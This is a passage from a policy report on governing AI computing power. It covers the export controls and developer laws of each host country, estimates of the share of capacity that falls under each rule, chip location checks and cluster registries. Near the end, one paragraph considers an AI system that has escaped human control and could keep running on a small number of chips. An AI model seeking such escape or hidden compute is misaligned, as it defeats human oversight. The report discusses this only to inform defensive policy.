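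AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) lists this rule as proposed but not enacted, and no such federal requirement appears to be in force. The requirement to identify customers rests on an earlier executive order, from January 2021, so the Commerce Department could still finalize that part. The requirement to report training runs came from the order that Trump revoked.

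California also came close to adopting an operator rule. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large clusters to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down that customer's work. SB 53 left these duties out.

Congress is considering a different approach, the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed 369 to 22, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026). If it passes, BIS will still have to write the rules. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* warns that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The bill aims to keep certain foreigners from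 using the chips, so even a broad version would not give the government information about what American companies train.

The current federal measures for frontier developers are voluntary. An August 2026 framework for frontier models is also unpublished (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*), so outsiders cannot check whether companies follow it.

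The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a public document from September 2026, asks AI developers to track their models' dangerous capabilities, make a dedicated team responsible for safety controls, hire an outside auditor and set up an independent board committee. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company signed it, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had agreed to have the teams and auditors in place by December 31.

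Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle have not signed the accord, although they own a large part of the world's accelerators and rent them to leading developers. The accord's recommendations concern models rather than data centers, so signing would not require a cloud company to check its customers' training runs.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, no matter where the developer is based or where it trained the model. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. On the assumptions used above for SB 53, about 3,300 H100s could do that much computation in three months.

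The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The notice can therefore arrive before training ends, and it is the closest that any of the main hosts' laws come to requiring a report of a training run. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. If the Commission asks, the developer must disclose how much computation and time the training took. The required documentation does not include the chips' location.

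Whether the law applies depends on where developers offer a model, not on where the accelerators that trained it are. It does not cover research and development before a model goes on the market, so a company could train a model in Sweden, offer it only in Asia and have none of these duties. All of them would apply if the company trained the same model in Texas and sold it in France.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, or order a developer to withdraw it. These powers are only four months old, and there is no publicly known case of officials using them to inspect a training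 cluster.

### The United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea

The UK has no law that sets duties for developers of large models. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, but developers give it access voluntarily. In July 2024, the government promised legislation on the most powerful models. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would extend security and incident-reporting duties to larger data centers. Those duties would protect the sites from attack but would not cover what customers train there.

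Japan's AI Promotion Act took full effect in September 2025. Under the act, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate problems and give advice. But the act sets no fines and no threshold for training computation.

South Korea's AI Basic Act is stricter. Since January 22, 2026, it has required developers to identify and reduce the risks of AI systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and to report the results to the science ministry. It also applies to activity abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, and large foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is trivial for a company that can afford such a training run. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

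### China

China's main AI rules regulate services. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a company to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before it offers a service that could influence public opinion. Officials can inspect the service and ask the company to explain its training data and algorithms. The measures set no computing threshold, and they exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the public in China. A company could therefore train a very large model for internal use without registering it.

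The government also influences which accelerators companies use. The same measures encourage "secure and trustworthy" chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones. The government did not publish this instruction as a law, but it works as a supply rule. It restricts which chips a data center can buy, but not what the center trains on them.

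China's real-name rules require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. No published national rule is known to require them to report training runs. This gap limits the government less than it would elsewhere, because Chinese security laws let officials demand information and technical help from companies. Outsiders cannot tell how often officials use these powers on AI data centers. The State Council put a comprehensive AI law on its work plan in 2023, but China has not yet passed one.

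### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia introduced its permit system for powerful AI chips of US origin in July 2025. *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026) describes how it works. Like the BIS rules, the system covers chips above certain levels of TPP and performance density, as well as computers that contain them. At least 30 days before moving such equipment out of or through Malaysia, a company must submit a form stating the chip model, destination, end user and intended use. Officials then decide whether the shipment needs a permit.

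The system also applies in free trade zones, such as the one at Kuala Lumpur's airport where customs officers intercepted the $12.2 million shipment of servers in October 2026. Officials said it was the fifth case that year that they had linked to one suspected smuggling network. The five cases involved goods worth over 100 million ringgit (about $24 million), enough to buy roughly 700 H100s at their release price. Popular AI notes that officials had made no arrests by late October and had not named the chips, so outsiders cannot check which thresholds the chips met.

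These seizures are the clearest evidence of enforcement by any host country in Southeast Asia, but the permit gives Malaysia no information about chips that stay in the country. A data center in Johor does not need a permit to install 10,000 accelerators, rent them to a foreign developer or let that developer train a model. The government's November advice to avoid blacklisted companies does not add a permit requirement for any of these activities.

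Singapore relies on its general trade and fraud laws. In February 2025, prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would receive servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The charges did not concern how the chips were used. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports that after the US announced its remote-access rule, two Singapore ministries said they did not condone companies using their links to Singapore to violate other countries' export controls. The ministries promised to act against anyone who breaks Singapore's laws, which is a narrower commitment than enforcing American laws. They were also asking the United States how Singapore companies could keep their access to the chips.

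### The Gulf states

The strictest known conditions on accelerators in the Gulf come from the United States. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each if they met security and reporting requirements. Such terms can regulate an operator in detail. The Federal Register notice on H200 sales to China, for example, requires customer screening.

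But unlike a law of the host country, license terms bind only the companies that accept them. If G42 broke its terms, the United States could punish it or stop sending chips, but the UAE could act only under its own laws. The detailed terms are not public, so outsiders cannot check how often the companies report or whether American officials visit the sites.

In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law, under which a foreign state's laws could govern certain data centers on Saudi territory. An American developer using such a center might be subject to American data rules even though the chips were in Saudi Arabia. The draft would not create duties for large training runs.

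### Rules for data centers in general

Several governments already collect information from data centers for reasons unrelated to AI safety. In the EU, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their power capacity and energy use every year. About 400 H100s and their servers draw that much, so the rule covers sites far too small to train a leading model. The reports could help officials find large clusters, but they do not identify the customers or the models. Norway has required data center operators to register with its communications authority since 2025.

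India comes closest to the customer-identification rule that the United States proposed. Since 2022, its cybersecurity agency has required data centers and cloud companies to record customers' verified names, addresses, ownership and reasons for renting, and to keep the records for at least five years. The requirement covers domestic customers as well as foreign ones, unlike the American proposal. Operators do not have to report training runs or measure how much computation a customer uses, and there is no public sign that India uses the records to oversee AI.

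Governments could extend rules like these to AI more easily than build a new system. An energy regulator already knows where the large sites are, and an operator that records customers' identities could also record how many accelerators each one rents. Verifying what each customer computes would still be the hard part.

Taiwan's most relevant rule, in force since June 2025, requires Taiwanese companies to get government permission to export products to Huawei or SMIC. The rule matters more than Taiwan's own computing capacity would suggest because of its role in making and packaging chips.

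Canada, Australia, Indonesia and Thailand have no known law that sets duties for large training runs or requires data centers to report them, though general laws on privacy, cybersecurity and exports apply. The table sorts the hosts by their own rules as of December 2026 and leaves out US license terms for chips abroad. "General" means a rule was not written for AI accelerators or AI models.

| Host | Supply rule | Operator rule | Developer rule | Evidence of inspection or reporting |
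|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Export licenses, but no limit on domestic purchases | None known for training runs | California; New York and Illinois from January 2027 | California's first public summary of incidents due in 2027 |
| European Union | General export controls | General: energy and cybersecurity | AI Act, above 10²⁵ operations | No known inspection of a training cluster |
| China | Official steering toward Chinese chips | General: customer identification | Registration of public AI services | Service registrations, but no known reports of training runs |
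| United Kingdom | General export controls | None known for training runs | None; voluntary testing | Tests of models, not of data centers |
| Japan | General export controls | None known for training runs | Cooperation, without fines | None known for training runs |
| South Korea | General export controls | None known for training runs | AI Basic Act, from 10²⁶ operations | No known inspection; fines delayed |
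| Malaysia | Permit for moving US-origin AI chips | None known for training runs | None known | Server seizures in 2026 |
| Singapore | General export controls and fraud law | General: cybersecurity | None known | Fraud charges in 2025 |
| UAE, Saudi Arabia | General trade controls | None known for training runs | None known | Reports under US licenses, not public |
| India | General export controls | General: customer identification | None known | No known use for AI |
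| Taiwan | Export permits, including for sales to Huawei | None known for training runs | None known | None known for training runs |
| Canada, Australia, Indonesia, Thailand | General trade controls | None known for training runs | None known | None known for training runs |

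## What share falls under each set of rules?

US export law can apply to about 96% of the world's AI computing power. About 11% is in countries known to require data centers to identify their customers, and no main host country is known to require reports of large training runs. The share under no known rule is therefore about 4%, 89% or 100%, depending on which of these rules is counted.

### The calculation

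The share under a rule is the sum of the shares of all the places, owners or chips to which it applies:

share under the rule = *s*₁*c*₁ + *s*₂*c*₂ + *s*₃*c*₃ + …

Each *s* is one group's share of world capacity in H100e. Each *c* is 1 if the rule applies to that group, 0 if it does not, and a fraction if it applies to part of the group. For example, if a rule covers half the capacity in a country with 10% of the world total, that country adds 5% to the sum. Every chip must belong to exactly one group, or Oracle's chips in Malaysia could count once as American and again as Malaysian. The share under no rule is 100% minus the sum.

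The calculation uses Epoch AI's customs-based country shares: 72% in the United States, 10% in China and 18% elsewhere. As before, it assumes these shares run through June 2026, when the world total was about 32 million H100e.

Here, "allied" means the members of the European Union plus Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea and Taiwan, the eight other partners to which the AI Diffusion Rule would have given the easiest access to chips. The term has no standard meaning, and this definition leaves out Singapore, India, Israel and the Gulf states, although some of them work closely with the United States.

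Epoch AI's summary does not divide the 18% among countries, so the allied share is a rough estimate. If the DayOne campus in Malaysia had the same mix of chips as the Abilene campus in Texas, it would have about 0.6 million H100e, or 2% of the world total. Allies would have the remaining 16% if no other host outside the allied group had any accelerators. Hosts outside the group would instead have about 15%, leaving 3% for allies, if every data center in Johor and Singapore held only accelerators, the first phase of Stargate UAE was running, and lower-middle-income countries had the 0.7 million H100e estimated earlier. That case is unrealistic because many halls in Johor and Singapore run ordinary cloud services. The table splits the 18% evenly between allies and other hosts, which gives allies 9%.

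### Shares under five definitions

**By host country**, every chip falls under some government, so the no-rule share is zero. The four groups' shares (72%, 9%, 10% and 9%) add up to 100%. These figures show which governments could regulate the chips, whether or not they have done so. Liu and Turobov point out that neither a company's headquarters nor an activity's location is enough to establish government control.

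**By owner's headquarters**, Chinese companies had just over 5% of capacity at the end of 2025, and US companies had between 77% and 95%. The American range can be narrowed using Nvidia's "sovereign AI" projects, which made up about 15% of its AI sales in 2025. If these projects also received 15% of the 13 million H100e that Nvidia has ever sold, and companies based outside the US and China owned all of it, those companies would have about 2 million H100e, or 10% of the world total. US companies would then have about 85% (100% − 5% − 10%). We don't know how the 10% is split between allied and other owners.

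**US export law** covers all AI chips except, possibly, those made in China. Chinese companies had made about 0.9 million H100e by the end of 2025. Half of Huawei's expected 2026 output adds 0.44 million, for a total of 1.34 million, or 4% of world capacity in mid-2026. The law may cover these chips too, because Chinese factories still use American machines.

China and India count as having **operator rules** because they require data centers or cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. China has 10% of world capacity and India has at most 2%. If India's share is taken as 1%, the total is 11%, and the other 89% is in countries without such a rule.

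**Developer rules** cover the United States (through state laws), China, the EU and South Korea. The United States has 72% of world capacity and China has 10%. The EU has less than 5%, so the table uses 3%, and South Korea has no major known site. Together they account for 85%, which leaves 15% under no developer rules.

| Definition | United States | Allied | China | Other governments | No rule |
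|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host country, mid-2026 | 72% (64–76%) | 9% (3–16%) | 10% (8–15%) | 9% (2–15%) | 0% |
| Owner's headquarters, end of 2025 | 85% (77–95%) | 10% (0–18%), including other governments | 5% (5–14%) | See allied | 0% |
| Reach of US export law, mid-2026 | 96% (94–100%) | – | – | – | 4% (0–6%) |
| Host has an operator rule, mid-2026 | 0% | 0% | 10% (8–15%) | 1% (0–2%) | 89% (83–92%) |
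| Host has a developer rule, mid-2026 | 72% (64–76%) | 3% (0–5%) | 10% (8–15%) | 0% | 15% (9–18%) |

All shares are shares of capacity, measured in H100e. The ranges are judgments about plausible errors, not statistical confidence intervals. For example, the low end for the United States as a host assumes that smuggling was at the top of Epoch AI's interval and that smugglers bought all the chips in the United States. The high end adds two percentage points for re-exports that the customs estimate may have missed, and two more for purchases since June.

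### Why the no-rule share varies so much

The share covered depends mostly on whether the definition includes American data centers, which hold 72% of world capacity. A definition that leaves them out covers at most 28%. The United States has export rules and state laws on developers, but no known federal rule that requires domestic data centers to identify their customers.

The share also depends on how strictly "covered" is defined. US export law covers 96% of capacity, but 72% is inside the United States, where companies do not need an export license to buy and use chips. That leaves 24%. Another 6% or so is foreign-made hardware already in China, where the US government has little power to enforce its rules. The law can have much practical effect only on the remaining 18%, and the US government does not require a license for much of that either.

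| What counts as covered | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| US export law has a claim on the chip | 96% | 4% |
| The host has a developer law, including US state laws | 85% | 15% |
| One of five leading US developers uses the chip (end of 2025) | 31% | 69% |
| The operator must identify customers or check for Chinese ownership | 28% | 72% |
| The chip is outside the United States and US export law has a claim on it | 24% | 76% |
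| The host has a national developer law | 13% | 87% |
| The host requires operators to identify customers | 11% | 89% |
| The host requires reports of large training runs | 0% | 100% |

The two figures for developer laws differ by 72 percentage points because the United States has state laws but no federal law. Neither figure is a good measure of how much computing the laws affect, because the laws apply to companies rather than buildings. Epoch AI's estimates of each developer's chip use are a better measure. The five US developers in its database used 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 31% of the world total. Adding up the low and high ends of the five estimates gives a range of 21–44%.

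The 28% for customer checks is China's 10% of capacity plus the 18% outside the United States and China. The 18% is included if the remote-access rule of the US Bureau of Industry and Security counts as an operator rule. That rule requires data centers abroad to check whether people or companies in arms-embargoed countries or Macau own or control their customers. The remaining 72% of capacity is in the United States, where US rules would require fewer customer checks than in countries such as Germany.

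US license terms can also impose duties on operators, but they apply to few chips. Even if G42 and Humain have each received the full equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips, the total is about 175,000 H100e, or 0.5% of world capacity.

### How far errors could move the shares

Errors in the counts change the shares much less than the choice of definition does, but some could still double China's share. The table ranks these errors by the size of their effect if left uncorrected.

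| Error | Effect without correction | What remains in the customs-based shares |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven coverage of clusters | US share anywhere from 63% to 84%, instead of 75% | Probably small |
| Dividing a new count by an old world total | China at 21% instead of 10% | None, if the dates match |
| Re-exports counted under the wrong country | US share too low by 10 points | About 2 points |
| Counting chips instead of computing power | China at 18% instead of 10% | Small |
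| Using shares that are a year old | US share too low by 4 points | About 2 points by December 2026 |
| Missing smuggled chips | China's share too low by 3 points, or 8 at most | Up to the same amount |

**Uneven coverage** mainly affects cluster databases, whose figures could be consistent with a true Chinese share of either 8% or 25%. The Federal Reserve economists left China out of their chart of planned clusters because they had too little information, so forecasts based on such data are even more lopsided. Customs estimates avoid most of this problem, but researchers can still miss accelerators shipped under an unexpected customs code, and countries may misclassify them to different degrees.

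Totals go out of date faster than shares. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that world capacity exceeded 15 million H100e. By the end of September, it was over 40 million. If capacity grows 2.5- to 3.3-fold a year, a year-old total is only 30–40% of the current one.

An old share is less misleading than an old total because its numerator and denominator are equally out of date. The US share, for example, should rise by only about four points in a year. Combining figures from different dates is a serious mistake. China had about 3.2 million H100e in mid-2026, and dividing that by the 15 million reported in January gives 21%, twice the correct share.

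Counting **re-exports** at their first destination would make the US share ten percentage points too low if a tenth of the world's accelerators reached American data centers through other countries. Tracing four fifths of these chips correctly would reduce the error to two points. The Hong Kong stockpile of 600,000 H200s that Crawford describes is almost 2% of world capacity in mid-2026, and researchers could count it under Hong Kong, China or neither.

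China's share is larger by chip count than by computing power because its average accelerator is weaker. 何 puts its share of chips at 18%. If the other 82% were split in the same proportions as computing power, the United States would have 66% of the world's chips, compared with 72% of its computing power. Counting chips would also raise the share covered by operator rules from 11% to about 19%.

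**Smuggling** has a smaller effect than the others at the median estimate, but it is the hardest to correct for. Researchers can match dates and convert units, but they cannot count the diversions that investigators have missed. In his interview with Tavenner, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compares smuggling to an iceberg that could be 50% or 90% underwater. The total would be twice the detected amount at 50% and ten times at 90%.

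Smuggling can affect several counts. Data on chip owners omit the university purchases that C4ADS found, shipments through Southeast Asia distort customs data, and hidden ownership means a company's headquarters may not show who controls the chips.

These errors also affect each definition differently. The operator-rule share is almost entirely China's share, so missing three points of smuggled chips in China makes it three points too low. The developer-rule share includes both China and the United States, so if smugglers bought the chips in the United States, the error only moves capacity between the two and the total stays at 85%. The reach of US export law depends mainly on how many chips China has made, so smuggling barely affects it.

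### Which errors cancel out

Independent errors partly cancel when researchers add up many sites or companies. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates for individual data centers to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the errors at its 99 sites are independent, the estimate for their combined power should be within about 5% of the true total in 80% of cases. That margin would be smaller if the sites were equal in size, but the five largest have 28% of the power.

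An error that changes every country's total by the same proportion also doesn't change the shares. If Epoch AI overestimated the price of every Nvidia chip by 10%, its count of those chips would be too low everywhere. This would change the shares only because countries differ in how much of their capacity comes from Nvidia.

Other errors bias every method in the same direction, so agreement between methods does not rule them out. One comes from measuring computing power by rated performance, which may not match performance in practice. Epoch AI reported that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of China's computing power, but only by this measure. If Huawei's chips achieved 30% less of their rated speed than other chips do, China would have had about 1.8 million H100e at the end of 2025 instead of 2 million, and its share would fall from 10% to 9%.

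The same unit could also understate China's capacity, because it doesn't account for the H20's fast memory. Counting each of the 1.5 million H20s in ChinaTalk's estimate as a full H100 would add about 1.3 million H100e and raise China's share to 15%. That share is probably too high, because many newer chips elsewhere also have more fast memory than the H100 and would need higher ratings. Still, China's share of capacity for running models may be several percentage points higher than its share for training them.

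The Federal Reserve note, the Taiwanese report and the MUFG and TRG figures discussed earlier also all draw on Epoch AI's data, so a mistake in Epoch AI's conversion from chips to H100e would carry over into much of this work. The customs shares are a partly separate check on the old cluster database, and the two US shares, 72% and 75%, are close. But a secret military cluster that used smuggled chips could be missing from both.

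### Checking where chips are

Regularly checking each chip's location would reduce the errors from re-exports and smuggling. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, assesses such checks as a way to enforce export controls. The researchers compared five kinds of methods: physical inspections, inspections of chips sent by mail, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based location verification, a form of geolocation, met all four criteria.

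Ping-based verification measures how long a signal takes to travel from a trusted server to a chip and back. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within two milliseconds, the signal traveled at most 400 kilometers round trip, so the chip is no more than 200 kilometers away. Shanghai is over 3,500 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so an answer from there would take at least 35 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the answer but cannot make the signal travel faster. Several servers in different places can narrow the location further.

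CSET considers the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Its researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. They recommend pings for routine checks and inspections to follow up on suspicious results. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) gives an older and lower estimate. It suggests that software checks could cost less than $1 million, about the price of 30 H100s, not including the cost of inspectors to investigate missing chips.

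According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best. Parts of Johor are closer to Singapore than that, so pings might not reveal which country a chip is in, and the answer there matters a lot for national shares. A well-resourced attacker might also fake a chip's location, for instance by stealing its secret key and having another computer answer for it. Even a correct location does not show who is using a chip remotely, so the method would not detect offshore rental to a Chinese company.

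Location checks would be most useful for statistics if the authorities also tracked chips that stop responding. These chips could be broken, retired, offline or smuggled. If 5% of exported chips stopped responding, at most 5% could have been smuggled, unless smugglers had faked some responses. This upper limit would be better evidence than the current assumption that investigators have detected between 10% and 80% of diverted computing power.

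The checks could be misleading if each owner were responsible for reporting its own chips, because smuggled chips change hands. CSET therefore recommends that a single body know where every chip should be, even after a resale, and that a certified third party run the servers. It also recommends letting companies try different methods before BIS decides whether to require one.

Nvidia said on November 30, 2026 that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out GPUs to use its existing tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool is free and that the requirement will affect Nvidia's partners in Malaysia and Singapore. Nvidia has not given a start date or said what will happen to companies that refuse.

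So far the tool covers just over 100,000 GPUs. Even if they were all B300s, they would amount to about 250,000 H100e, less than 1% of world capacity. According to Voltgrid News, the tool relies on signed self-reports that work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Nvidia had shipped about 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, or roughly 7 million H100e, about a third of world capacity at the end of that year. Older Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Huawei's Ascends would need another method.

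### Bills that would require it

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of verification for exported accelerators. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on March 26, 2026, a week after the indictment in the Supermicro smuggling case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to add it to the annual defense bill, along with two other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment. On December 3, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed bills that would tighten restrictions on chip sales to China and that committee members want in the defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Congress nearly always passes the defense bill, but none of these measures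 is law yet.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March version of the bill, which lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic" on-site audits. The bill therefore does not necessarily require pings. Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that inspections should be random or come at very short notice, because the owner of a site could move incriminating items before a predictable audit. If the final law allows scheduled audits alone, it may not much improve data on where chips are.

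Industry and lawmakers also disagree about whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's new requirement for foreign cloud companies makes it harder to argue that tracking is impossible, although a voluntary tool that relies on self-reports is easier to build than one that must withstand smugglers.

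Even if Congress passes the March version this month, the Commerce Department will have up to a year to impose the requirement. It would apply only to chips exported, re-exported or transferred abroad after the requirement takes effect, so accelerators that stay where they are would be exempt. If capacity abroad keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, the requirement could cover 60% of that capacity by the end of 2028. It would not cover the 72% of world capacity that is in the United States.

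### Registries of large clusters

A registry would be a better way to count domestic capacity. It would require operators above a certain size to tell the government where each cluster is, how many accelerators it has and which models they are. None of the main host governments is publicly known to keep such a registry. President Biden's 2023 order would have created something close to one in the United States, but the government never finished the reporting rule.

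A registry could cover a lot of capacity with few entries because computing power is concentrated in the largest sites. The 99 data centers in Epoch AI's dataset have an estimated 46% of the world's computing power. The threshold in Biden's order, about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision, would have included sites much smaller than the current leaders. Huawei's Horinger data center, at 81,000 H100e, would exceed it if it were in the United States, and Colossus 2 has more than 20 times the threshold.

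Compulsory reporting with one threshold would also remove much of the uneven coverage in today's cluster databases, which depend on newspapers, published permits and satellite images. A registry could list the owner, operator and main tenants separately, so governments could calculate several of the shares above from the same records. Each entry would need one party responsible for reporting the hardware, even if several companies used it, to avoid counting chips twice.

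Officials could check the registry against sales. Suppose manufacturers reported selling 10 million H100e to buyers in one country, and registered clusters there contained 7 million. The other 3 million would be in small clusters, in storage, retired, re-exported or missing. A registry of individual chips, which the IAPS paper recommends to support location checks, would help tell these cases apart because each serial number could appear only once.

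Companies could still split a cluster into sites below the threshold or fail to register it, and smugglers would have no reason to register. Inspectors could check grid connections and satellite images for large unregistered sites, as Epoch AI does now, but small ones would be hard to find. Governments may also refuse to share the entries for security reasons. If only the United States and its allies kept registries and pooled them, the records could cover sites with up to about 81% of world capacity, but researchers would still have to estimate China's share from customs data and smuggling estimates.

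## How much could be done with the uncovered remainder?

One percent of the world's AI computing power is about 480,000 H100e, based on a projected total of about 48 million H100e in early December 2026. That is more than the 386,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used at the end of 2024. Some of the chips in the world total are not yet installed, so 1% of working capacity is about 300,000 to 400,000 H100e.

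In mid-2026, the total was 32 million H100e. US export law may not reach 4% of that, or about 1.3 million H100e. Countries without a developer law had 15%, or 4.8 million, and countries that do not require operators to identify customers had 89%, or 28 million.

### From chips to training runs

The size of a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice, times the number of seconds. For 100,000 H100e running for 90 days at 40% of their rated speed:

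100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

The figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second is an H100's speed at 16-bit precision. Pilz and colleagues recorded the Colossus cluster in March 2025 as having 200,000 chips and performing 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second, which works out to the same speed per chip.

The table uses the same assumptions to convert legal thresholds and known models into chips. The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are Epoch AI estimates cited by Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

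| Threshold or training run | Operations | H100e needed for 90 days | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 3,300 | 0.007% |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 7,000 | 0.01% |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 22,000 | 0.05% |
| California, New York, South Korea | 10²⁶ | 33,000 | 0.07% |
| The example above | 3 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 0.2% |
| Grok 4, the largest known run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 170,000 | 0.35% |
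| 1% of the world total | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 480,000 | 1% |

In three months, one percent of the world's capacity could perform nearly three times the computation used in the largest known training run. Epoch AI identifies that run as xAI's Grok 4, but developers publish little about their newest models. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so larger runs have probably taken place since Grok 4's.

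Training runs above 10²⁶ operations are no longer rare. The first in Epoch AI's data was Grok 3 in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

Single sites are now big enough for runs of this size. The world's largest data center in September 2024 had 100,000 H100e, and the record has doubled every seven months since that summer, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2, with 1.48 million H100e, could finish the example run in six days. Outside the United States, the DayOne campus in Johor may have about 600,000 H100e. Huawei's Horinger data center, with 81,000 H100e, could perform 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

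### What the example gets wrong

The example assumes that one developer can gather 100,000 H100e, but the uncovered capacity belongs to many owners in many countries, and most of it is already in use. OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to run models for customers. Supply is also tight. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% that year. A newcomer would have to outbid existing users, though a government could instead take over the chips on its territory.

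A final training run also uses only part of the computing needed to develop a model. Most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. A developer with just enough chips for the final run would not know which training methods to use. But followers can skip much of this experimentation by learning from the leaders, and Epoch AI finds that new capabilities usually become widely available in less than a year.

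Other assumptions make the estimate too low. Major developers now often train at 8-bit precision, which would double the result to 6 × 10²⁶ operations. A developer could also train for a year instead of 90 days and get four times as much computation.

More computation does not guarantee a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that observers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5, which used about an eighth as many operations. Better training methods can make up for fewer chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, four years from now, about 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 10²⁶ today, and 330 H100e could do the work of 33,000.

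If world capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year while the compute needed to train a model of fixed capability falls threefold, the share of that capacity needed to train the model will fall almost eightfold each year (3 × 2.6). A remainder too small to matter this year could therefore matter a great deal in two years, even if its share of the total stayed the same.

### Running a model takes far fewer chips

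Training Llama 3.1-405B, a model that Meta lets anyone download, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 13,000 H100e running for 90 days. Its 405 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the model, take up 405 gigabytes at 8-bit precision. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so six chips can hold the model and a standard eight-chip server can run it. One percent of the world's capacity could run 60,000 copies at once.

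Today's leading models may be larger, and their developers do not publish the sizes. But Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

This matters for any plan to deny computing power to an AI system that has escaped human control. Such a system would need only enough chips to run, a tiny fraction of the number needed to train it. Scher and colleagues therefore concentrate on preventing dangerous training. They write that once a model exists that can cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control the running of models too, which would require more invasive measures.

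### Training across distant sites

Slow links between sites have traditionally kept the training of large models in one place, but newer methods need less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites combine their results only occasionally. The copies diverge between these updates, which wastes some computation.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. Covenant-72B, a more recent model trained this way, has 72 billion. Both are much smaller than Llama 3.1-405B, and it remains unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier.

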